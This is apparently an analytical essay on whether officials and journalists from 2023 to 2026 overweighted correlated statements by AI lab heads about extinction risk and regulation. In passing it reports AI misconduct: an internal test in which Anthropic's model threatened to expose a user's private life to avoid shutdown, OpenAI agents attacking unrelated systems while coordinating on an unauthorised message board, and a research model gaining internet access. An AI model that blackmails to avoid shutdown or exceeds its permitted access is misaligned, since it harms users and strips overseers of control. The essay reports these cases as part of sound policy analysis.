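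Other coverage was sceptical from the start. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* suggested that the statement might be "more of the same hype" and included critics more concerned about the harm AI was already doing. Will Douglas Heaven, in an article reposted by The Living Library, called the Center "an agenda-pushing research organization". These writers asked about motives but seldom about whether the signatories had drawn on the same evidence.

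### What studies of the coverage found

No published content analysis appears to have counted whom each press story about the extinction statement quoted, or how many stories relied on the statement alone. The closest work is a master's thesis, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025). Horváthová searched British newspapers for articles about AI as an existential risk in the six months after ChatGPT's release and found 196 relevant ones in 33 newspapers, with a peak in May 2023. Most mentioned the risk only in passing. She read five closely and found that they tended to present it "as a quote from some person of influence" and move on to something else.

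Only one of the five articles was about the Center's statement. It ran to 439 words in The Independent and quoted Hassabis, Altman, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, without questioning their intentions. Altman and Sutskever both worked at OpenAI. This fits double-counting by quotation, in which each name looks like another piece of evidence, with no argument connecting them. But five articles are a very small sample, Horváthová's search ended on the day the statement came out, and she describes herself as an opponent of the focus on distant AI catastrophes.

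In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied AI coverage in general, using 5,846 articles from 18 American, British and Indian news sites. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 before ChatGPT's release to 842 afterwards. Using software that labels what each phrase is about, they found that warning language became up to three times as common in sentences about AI, and that references to leaders and to people's statements also increased.

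Two coders also read 400 sentences that mentioned danger. The share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one coder's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Part of the increase came from concrete worries, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share that referred to broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled. These vaguer sentences convey alarm but give readers little they could check. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT or any other specific factor caused the change.

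Studies disagree about whom journalists quote, but two from 2024 found that industry sources are prominent. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles about AI from early 2024 worked in commercial technology. Nielsen (2024) reviewed earlier research and also concluded that industry sources tend to lead the coverage.

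German newspapers spread their attention more widely. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, identified 1,247 quoted speakers in coverage of text-generating AI from November 2022 to April 2024. About 30% came from business and 30% from science. Musk and Altman appeared most often, but together they made up only about 5% of the total, and few people appeared in more than one article. Among the experts, however, people who build AI outnumbered those who study how it works by two to one. Because the study covered AI in general, it shows only that readers could have heard other voices, not whether stories about extinction quoted a similar range of people.

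Extinction was a minor theme in news coverage of AI risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 6.7% of its North American sample and 9.0% of its European one. Harm to society, the most common category in North America, appeared in 50.9% of the sample there. The press is unlikely to have overwhelmed officials with talk of extinction over the whole period, though it may have come close in the week or two after May 30.

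### How much weight the warnings got

There is perhaps a 65% chance that at least some senior officials in 2023 took the number of people warning about AI as stronger evidence than it was. Von der Leyen's use of "hundreds" and Schumer's show of hands are the best evidence for this. The estimate is not higher because both could have been citing convenient support for policies they already favoured.

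The chance that this mistake changed a major government measure that year is much lower, perhaps 15%. Nearly all the measures were cheap, voluntary or already under way, so an official who counted the lab heads as only one and a half independent sources would still have had reason to adopt them. The most likely exception is the new set of European duties for general-purpose models. Researchers would need the negotiators' private papers to settle that case, because the public speeches do not show whether the negotiators would have yielded to one warning as readily as to hundreds.

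News outlets reprinted the same texts and sometimes presented the repetition as growing agreement. It is unknown whether this misled officials, since most ministers and senators had staff who could quickly read the original statement.

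## Did they overweight the reassurance that followed?

After 2023, AI executives made reassuring remarks in letters to legislators, submissions to the White House, testimony and essays, but no group of them signed a statement saying that the danger was small. Their remarks mixed three claims: that the risk of catastrophe is small, that regulation would do harm, and that the benefits of AI will be large. The heads of the frontier labs all said the benefits would be large and some said regulation would do harm, but almost none said the risk was small.

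Only a claim about the size of the risk is good evidence about it. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% can still oppose a licensing law because it would cost his company money or because he thinks it would let China overtake the United States. Suppose a company head would oppose such a law in 90% of cases if AI was safe and 80% if it was dangerous. His opposition then has a likelihood ratio of 0.89. A senator who starts with a 5% estimate that AI is dangerous should lower it to 3.2% after hearing four such executives if they are independent, and to 4.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If she mistakes each statement for a denial of danger with a ratio of ⅓, she will end at 0.9%, which is far too low, even if she avoids correlation neglect by allowing for the overlap.

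### The fight over California's bill

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. On August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it and call for federal rules instead. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any of its provisions. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had also sent him letters of concern, and Meta said the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI.

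Anthropic disagreed. In an earlier letter, it had refused to support the original text but called the bill's core aims worthy and offered its support if legislators made changes (Anthropic). After they adopted many of those changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain (Anthropic (2024)). He sent that letter on the same day as OpenAI's. Musk backed the bill a few days later, so the four leading labs were split.

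The legislature passed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, but he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also recruited academics and industry experts to advise him. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, had opposed the bill too. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she cited her committee's long experience with AI and her own reading of the text. She thought the bill gave too much attention to hypothetical dangers, but she did not base that judgment on how many executives agreed. Her district is in Silicon Valley, which might also have influenced her.

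### What the companies asked Washington for

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their July 2024 platform, before any of the company statements described here. The Trump administration then invited suggestions for an "AI Action Plan" and received more than 8,700, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

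OpenAI's submission began with a quotation from a Trump order about American "global dominance" in AI (OpenAI (2025)). The company cited competition with China as a reason to protect it from state AI bills and copyright limits (Meyer (2025), *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*). Google asked the government to override a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, according to TechTarget. Just Security compared submissions from companies, think tanks and civil society groups and found that they converged on energy, export controls and federal rules that would override state ones.

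Some of that convergence came from how the White House framed its question. It had asked how to support American dominance without excessive regulation, and respondents who wanted influence had reason to answer in those terms. Even so, Anthropic asked the government to test powerful models for national security risks.

### The hearing of May 8, 2025

Altman returned to the Senate two years after he had asked it to license powerful AI systems. He testified to the Commerce Committee with Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval" process like Europe's would be. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the official record, shows that Altman said it would be "disastrous". Su and Smith agreed, and Smith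 added that preapproval requirements would slow innovation. Intrator said only that a patchwork of rules would cause friction.

That afternoon Cruz told Fox News Digital that "all four of the witnesses, all coming from different parts of the AI universe" had agreed it would be disastrous. He called this one of the day's most consequential pieces of testimony, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. He exaggerated Intrator's answer, and he cited the witnesses' variety as a reason to trust their agreement, as Schumer had with his show of hands in 2023.

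The four companies were closely connected. Su told the committee that AMD had "deep partnerships with Microsoft and OpenAI". Smith explained that Microsoft's Copilot products start with OpenAI's models and that the two companies decide together whether a model is safe to release. CoreWeave sold computing power to both, and Microsoft alone provided 62% of its revenue in 2024. All four would have lost money if a licensing system had slowed the construction of data centres. The executives also answered one after another, so the other three had heard Altman before they spoke.

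Their agreement was still some evidence on Cruz's question, because each witness knew their own company's costs. The other witnesses also did not always follow Altman. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set AI standards, Altman said no, though such standards could help, and the other three said yes. Altman later said he was fine with the others' position, provided the industry worked out the standards first.

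At the end, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on state AI regulation "or some form of Federal preemption". Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of one light federal approach. Su favoured an "aligned Federal approach", Intrator agreed with both, and Smith said yes. Since the question offered two options, the answers do not show that anyone on the panel supported a ten-year ban.

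### Did anyone say the risk was small?

Altman came closest when he said in his written testimony that "the good will outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude". Orders of magnitude means at least a hundred to one. Assuming a catastrophe would do as much harm as a good outcome would do good, his claim holds only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 1%. But he may have been comparing only AI's ordinary benefits and harms, not catastrophe.

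The rest of his testimony was less reassuring. Altman expected artificial general intelligence, by which he meant systems that work at human level in many fields, to arrive during Trump's term, and he said it would create new risks. When Senator John Fetterman asked about the singularity, the idea that AI might begin to improve itself, Altman recommended "humility and some caution". He also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough. He said he feared regulation more than before because he had "learned more about how the world works", and he cited no new finding about AI safety.

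The other three lab heads did not call the risk small. Earlier that year, Musk had told Cruz in an interview that there was a 20% chance of AI annihilating humanity within a decade. Hassabis said in July 2025 that the chance of catastrophe was above zero and probably not negligible. The four men's positions in this period were roughly as follows:

| Lab head | The risk is small | Regulation would do harm | The benefits will be large |
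|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Came close in May 2025 | Yes, for state laws and prior approval | Yes |
| Amodei | No | Backed the amended SB 1047 and opposed a ban on state laws | Yes |
| Hassabis | No | His parent company opposed state rules | Yes |
| Musk | No, 20% | Backed SB 1047 | Yes |

The column on benefits is the only one in which they all agree. In September 2024, Altman published an essay about a coming "Intelligence Age" of prosperity, a phrase OpenAI (2025) repeated when it summarised its submission to the White House. The next month, Amodei wrote at length about AI's promise for medicine and the economy. Both had a commercial interest in promoting AI's benefits. Amodei also argued that people underestimate both the benefits and the risks.

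### Dissent, and the end of the period

The clearest dissent came on June 5, 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In a guest essay in The New York Times, Amodei opposed the ban, writing that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" for it (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He asked for federal rules that would make AI companies disclose how they test their models (summarised in CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). He also described an internal test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a user's private life to stop him shutting it down.

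Legislators could learn more from his essay than from another endorsement of light regulation, because it contained an observation from inside a laboratory and went against what Altman and the other witnesses had said a month before. A ban on state AI laws would also have spared Anthropic the cost of complying with them. Critics reply that Anthropic gains from rules that burden smaller rivals, but a disclosure rule is a weak way to burden them. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, a narrower California bill that Newsom signed that month.

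The executives were most united against regulation between March and May 2025, and no single event ended the period. In December 2025, Trump announced a "ONE RULE" order against state AI laws, which the National Law Review expected companies like OpenAI to welcome. By July 2026, Clark said everyone at the frontier agreed on outside testing. In August, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) covered a dispute over Amodei's proposals for regulation. July 2026 is therefore a reasonable end date, though Amodei had never joined the reassurance.

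### Vance and Sacks

At an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, three months before the Senate hearing, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator. He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025)). He urged suspicion of large established companies that ask for safety rules, since the rules might serve the companies more than the public, and he did not cite agreement among executives. He was discounting their earlier warnings because they shared an interest, and the same correction applies equally to their reassurance.

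David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the boldest official claim about risk. On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted it. He argued that if AI were about to improve itself rapidly, one company would have pulled far ahead, but the leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan but no lab heads.

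Sacks reasoned from the performance of AI models rather than from the number of people who agreed with him, so this is not correlation neglect. His inference was still too strong. Similar scores among rivals are evidence against a runaway lead in 2025, but rivals would also have had similar scores that year if rapid self-improvement were to begin a few years later. Similar scores are also weak evidence about dangers that do not require a single leader, such as several companies losing control of their systems. Sacks conceded that the situation "could change". Eleven months later, employees of frontier companies warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research.

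In November 2025, Sacks attributed public distrust of AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by a few billionaires (Fortune (2025)), in effect arguing that the warnings of danger were not independent. A shared donor is a reason to discount the warnings it funds, but not polls of the public, most of whom the donors do not pay, or warnings from competing companies. Companies that sell AI also share an interest, but he seems not to have raised that when they opposed regulation. In January 2026, he was still warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune (2026)), and that August he mocked Amodei's proposals. If the executives' opposition to regulation had persuaded him, their growing support for it should have made him reconsider.

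### The senators

Cruz also held his views before he heard the evidence. In his opening statement on May 8, he praised the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s and announced a bill to exempt AI developers from some rules. Smith pointed out that Cruz had published an article on the subject the year before. Cruz also said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported testing and guidance. He knew that companies were divided, but he dismissed those who disagreed with him and counted the four who agreed. After the hearing, he referred to Musk's estimate of the danger and said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American.

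Cruz seems to have quoted executives selectively. If he had treated each one as an independent witness, Musk's 20% and the split over SB 1047 would have worried him. He also had more control over the evidence than most listeners, because a committee's chairman chooses most of its witnesses. If he could always find four executives who opposed prior approval, he could learn nothing from their unanimity. Neither Amodei nor Musk was on the panel.

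The officials may even have influenced the executives. Altman told the committee that Cruz's remarks had "inspired" him to depart from his script. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a blog post by thezvi that contrasts Altman's 2023 and 2025 testimony, suggests that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. If executives adjust what they say to please a new administration, an official who then cites them as confirmation is counting his own opinion twice. This cannot be the whole explanation, since OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 before the election, when Democrats held the White House and the governorship of California.

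One senator, the Montana Republican Tim Sheehy, did say the witnesses made him worry less about catastrophe. He said he slept better about "Terminator and Skynet", the killer machines of the films, knowing that the witnesses were "behind the wheel". He was joking, and none of them had answered a question yet. Still, his remark shows how easily a listener can turn confidence in the speakers into confidence about the risk.

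Schatz did not treat the industry's optimism as settling the matter. When he spoke of an "emerging consensus", he meant that no senator on the committee wanted European-style preapproval. He then asked Altman whether self-regulation would be enough, and later sent written questions about whether OpenAI still kept its earlier safety commitments.

The Senate vote on July 1, 2025 is the best evidence that the executives' agreement had limited influence. The House had passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, and Cruz had championed a version in the Senate, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates their opposition, since a compromise had just collapsed and Cruz himself voted to remove the ban. Republican governors had objected to the ban, and so had Senator Marsha Blackburn, who wanted states to be able to protect children and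 musicians. Amodei's essay may have helped defeat it, but these objections would probably have been enough on their own.

Two senators who served throughout did not follow Altman when he changed his mind about government approval. In September 2025, Blumenthal, who had chaired Altman's 2023 hearing, and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme.

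### How the press treated the change

The studies of news coverage described earlier do not compare how journalists treated the 2023 warnings and the later reassurance, so the only evidence available is individual reports. Some, like policymakers, counted how many executives agreed. The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* said that the four witnesses had "unanimously urged" lawmakers to streamline policy. That was accurate, but readers could not tell from "unanimously" how closely the companies were tied.

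Other reporters examined the speakers' records. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a "notable shift in posture" among industry leaders such as Altman since 2023. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that he faced "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers". Unlike in 2023, reporters could compare what Altman said with his own earlier testimony. Readers who learned that a witness had reversed himself under a new government had good reason to discount what he said, whichever version they preferred.

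### A weaker case than 2023

There is perhaps a 45% chance that at least one senior official took the executives' agreement about regulation as stronger evidence than it was, compared with 65% for the warnings of 2023. Cruz's remark about the four witnesses is as clear an example of treating the number of people who agree as evidence as anything from 2023, but he had made up his mind before he heard them. Executives gave few assurances that the risk itself was small, so the chance that officials double-counted those is lower, perhaps 15%.

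The chance that such double-counting changed a major government measure is about 5%, compared with 15% for 2023. The most consequential change was Trump's revocation of Biden's order, which ended a light requirement that companies report safety tests. Trump's party had promised the revocation six months before he took office, although dropping a light precaution is also what double-counted reassurance would produce. The executives' preferred policy failed in Congress. The new administration mostly listened to people whose views suited it, and it would probably have found such people even if the companies had disagreed more.

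## How did lawmakers treat the AI executives' agreement of September 2026?

In September 2026, American officials more often gave the executives' agreement too little weight than too much. Few treated the four endorsements of a slowdown as independent evidence, and the president dismissed them outright. Congress was already alarmed before the executives spoke, and by early December it had not passed a law.

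### From one resignation to four lab leaders

On Tuesday, September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic after four months. He gave up his equity in the company and wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. By Friday, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026).

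Amodei published his essay on Saturday morning. Berkowitz gives the times of the replies:

| Time on September 12 (Eastern) | Speaker | What he said | What he committed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei | The industry must slow down | Giving outside evaluators employee-like access |
| About 11 a.m. | Musk | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman | He agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | The same access for evaluators |
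| 7 p.m. | Hassabis | The direction was correct, but the details needed work | Nothing specific |

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted companies to continue training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

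### One essay and three replies

This sequence resembles Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, with Amodei's essay in the place of computer A's estimate and the three replies in the place of the intermediaries' reports. The overlap was easy to see because Musk and Altman named Amodei in their posts and Hassabis named his essay. But the participants in Bonn could remove the first estimate from each report to recover the new information. Readers can't do that with "Dario is right", because they can't tell whether Musk had test results of his own or simply liked the essay.

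The four men also had months to influence one another. In June, Anthropic said it would bring together governments, researchers and rival companies to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained at the time that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI.

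The employees' letter came out in July and had 1,134 signatures by the 28th, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Amodei linked to the letter and used its phrase "pacing the frontier". Later in September, OpenAI representatives said they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). If those talks took place before September 12, which is unclear, the executives may have known one another's views before any of them posted.

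Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Amodei had also all worked for the same company. A lawmaker who heard from those four and Altman that week would have heard from five people from only two companies.

The overlap was only partial, however. Amodei's second reason concerned an incident involving OpenAI's models, and Altman's staff had the records of what those models had done, so Altman did not need to learn about it from the essay. Amodei added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. At least two companies had therefore made their own observations, though their errors may be related because they train similar models in similar ways.

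### What the replies could add

Altman's reply was probably the most informative. He made a commitment that outsiders could later check. The day before the essay appeared, he had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a share sale can be expensive, but OpenAI had other ways to raise money. By the end of the month it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

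Musk's reply was less surprising than it looked. Berkowitz noted that he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, and a holdout who changes his mind usually has a reason. But Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, as Grech (2026) pointed out in *Dario Is Right*, and had put the chance of annihilation at 20%, so anyone who knew this could have expected him to agree. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as the current winner of the AI race, and Musk may also have stood to gain, since companies that are behind benefit when the leader slows down.

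Hassabis took nine hours to reply, long enough to consult colleagues at Google, and he endorsed only the general direction. He was no longer DeepMind's chief executive, so his opinion did not bind the company.

Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's remedy without endorsing his forecast. An official who concluded that four lab leaders expected AI to take over the internet within a year would have misread them, whether or not their views were independent. Their agreement also required little of them at first. On September 16, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that nobody had named a model that the agreement would delay.

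A rough calculation shows how much evidence the replies might provide. Suppose the essay has a likelihood ratio of 3, and that each of the other men had a 60% chance of endorsing it if the danger was real. If it was not real, suppose the chance was 30% for Altman, 40% for Hassabis and 50% for Musk. Their endorsements then have likelihood ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1.2. If the three men decided separately, the joint ratio, including the essay's, is 10.8, and a senator who initially thought there was a 5% chance that the danger was real should raise that to 36%.

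She should move to only 14% if the replies add nothing, and to 81% if all four statements are independent and as strong as the essay. The percentages used for the replies are guesses. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 for each of the three replies would take her to 21%, and a ratio of 2 for each would take her to 56%.

### Officials who counted the companies

"Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated," Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat in the House, told Solender. He was contrasting AI regulation, which he called straightforward, with the national debt. He cannot have meant the four lab leaders' agreement, because his remark appeared the day before the essay. He cited the industry's consent to show that a law would face little opposition, rather than to prove that AI was dangerous. That is reasonable, since a company's support for regulation is better evidence of what the company will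 accept than of how large the risk is.

The clearest appeal to agreement came from an advocate, Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) wrote that the "convergence" of insiders and chief executives should change the debate. He based this on Coxon, Amodei and Altman, but Coxon and Amodei came from the same company, and Altman was agreeing with Amodei.

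But Carson also described what OpenAI and outside evaluators had found about the summer's incident. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while planning their attack. He mainly demanded that companies be required to report such incidents and give auditors guaranteed access. His case for both would be nearly as strong if no executive had said anything.

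Vice President JD Vance treated the number of companies that agreed as a reason to be more suspicious. On September 14, he told reporters he felt "a little bit weird" that "so many frontier AI tech companies" were begging the government to regulate them, and he compared their requests to a Trojan horse. He did not explain what he thought they wanted, according to *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS.

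Vance had voiced the same suspicion in Paris in 2025. But if all the companies have the same motive for seeking regulation, the number of them asking for it is no better evidence of a plot than of danger. A fifth company with that motive would also ask, and Vance would learn nothing from it. He did not dismiss the risk, and said the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China.

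### Officials who gave it no weight

President Trump rejected the slowdown while in Ireland, arguing it would help China. On September 14, he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Grech. Trump later called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX".

If he was right that the executives had coordinated, their four statements would count as one, with a likelihood ratio of 3 in the example above. To reduce that ratio to 1, he would need reason to think that Amodei would have been just as likely to publish the essay if AI were safe. Amodei might have had commercial reasons to publish it even if AI were safe, but those reasons cannot account for the OpenAI incident, which outside evaluators had also investigated.

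Distrusting the executives would not by itself justify rejecting precautions that impose little burden either. A senator who gave their statements no weight would still be at 5%, which is high enough to justify such precautions. Trump's argument about China is a different objection, about the harm of slowing down, and it is much stronger against a pause than against a duty to report incidents.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, was more careful at first. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and proposed to judge them by their actions, which would be better evidence than another endorsement. Both companies partly met his challenge. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on September 20 and resumed on October 1. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused because a research model had gained limited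 internet access, so the pause was not simply a result of the executives' agreement. Anthropic later disclosed that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

These delays were short, and Sacks could fairly call them insufficient. But on November 30, he again accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, arguing that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's proposals and the makers of small custom models cannot. That is a sensible argument about how to write a law, but it would apply equally if the danger were real, so it is not a reason to disbelieve the warning.

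The top Democrat on one House committee dismissed Coxon before any of the four leaders had spoken. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker told Solender anonymously, adding that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Anyone who discounts extreme predictions will be hardest to convince when the danger is greatest. The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI partly because, in their view, it would be "a waste" to have existing staff learn about the subject in depth. But officials who distrust the witnesses need staff who can check their claims more than most officials do.

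Other lawmakers may hardly have weighed the executives' testimony. House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) quoted Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, saying that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked why anyone would expect a Congress that could not pass a budget to deal with AI. Congress might have done nothing even if all its members had judged the evidence perfectly.

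### How the press described the agreement

Many journalists treated the agreement as remarkable because the companies were rivals. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it "a rare moment", and ABC News said the leading voices in AI "rarely agree". Rarity makes agreement more informative only if nothing besides the merits of the position could have brought the rivals together. The executives had all just seen the same incident and the same resignation, and Congress, 51 days from an election, was under pressure to act.

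Associated Press' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) soon covered a split within the industry over a coordinated slowdown. Two days after Altman publicly agreed with Amodei, their companies still differed over bipartisan talks on AI in the Senate Commerce Committee. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let companies police themselves, according to Gold and Wu (2026) in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

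On September 27, ABC News published an Associated Press article about the companies' alarm over safety and what they stood to gain. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Both companies also needed investors. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction drew attention away from present dangers such as the military use of AI.

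Karpf made a similar point about Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. He did not think Amodei was insincere, but argued that the company should not decide how fast the industry moves.

It is hard to know how much a share sale should reduce the weight of these warnings, since a reputation for caution may attract some investors while talk of catastrophe may put others off. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" but also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies include warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. OpenAI had put off its own sale. The two companies' interests overlapped only partly, which is a reason to discount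 their agreement only in part.

As in 2023, journalists asked much more about motives than about whether the executives were relying on the same evidence. But readers could see the overlap more easily this time, because many reports mentioned that Amodei had written an essay and the others had agreed with it.

### What governments did next

The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on September 23, and Altman attended. The council had first debated AI in 2023, so the meeting is weak evidence that the executives' agreement changed the council's priorities.

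On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The heads of Meta and Nvidia had not been among the four men who called for a slowdown, and the one-page text did not commit anyone to slow down.

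Basu described the accord as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures, which alone might have been enough to produce it. The executives' influence is easier to see in the accord's provision for outside evaluators, which resembled the commitment Amodei and Altman had made 17 days earlier. Amodei called the accord "a start" in September. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he noted that the accord had advocated steps similar to his own. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. His first essay had called for cooperation with China, but the two governments agreed on the hotline during a state visit that month, which they had probably been preparing for much longer.

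Before the essay was published, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, already had a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders had also announced that he would try to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They were Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The proposals, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI's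 capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei proposed in September. Its drafters may have taken ideas from him, but they could have done so even if Musk, Altman and Hassabis had never replied. An essay can influence a bill through useful proposals, regardless of how many people endorse it.

### The second round of warnings

On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always control AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, the UK Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His warning was close to Amodei's first reason for slowing down. The companies have the best evidence on whether AI might soon do this, but Burnham could also consult Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models itself. He wanted international principles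 before a British law, according to Business Quarter.

Amodei published his second essay on the same day. He proposed independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed humans'. Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

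These statements depended less visibly on one another than those of September 12, because the three lab leaders wanted different measures rather than simply endorsing one text. That makes copying less likely, though they may have coordinated the timing. VandeHei and Allen noted that the same companies were "begging, louder" and concluded, "Maybe we should believe them."

The same column contained new evidence for the November warnings, which was a better reason to believe them than their volume. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly thought their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Anthropic had also delayed its next model, at some cost to itself, and disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though experts thought the attack would need impractical amounts of computing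 power.

### What the agreement changed

The public learned in July that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, and OpenAI and outside evaluators had published detailed reports by mid-September. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the incident. But the rush of calls for action in Congress began only after Coxon's post, which contained no new technical findings. Members reacted more strongly to his resignation than to the hack, and they did so four days before the executives' agreement.

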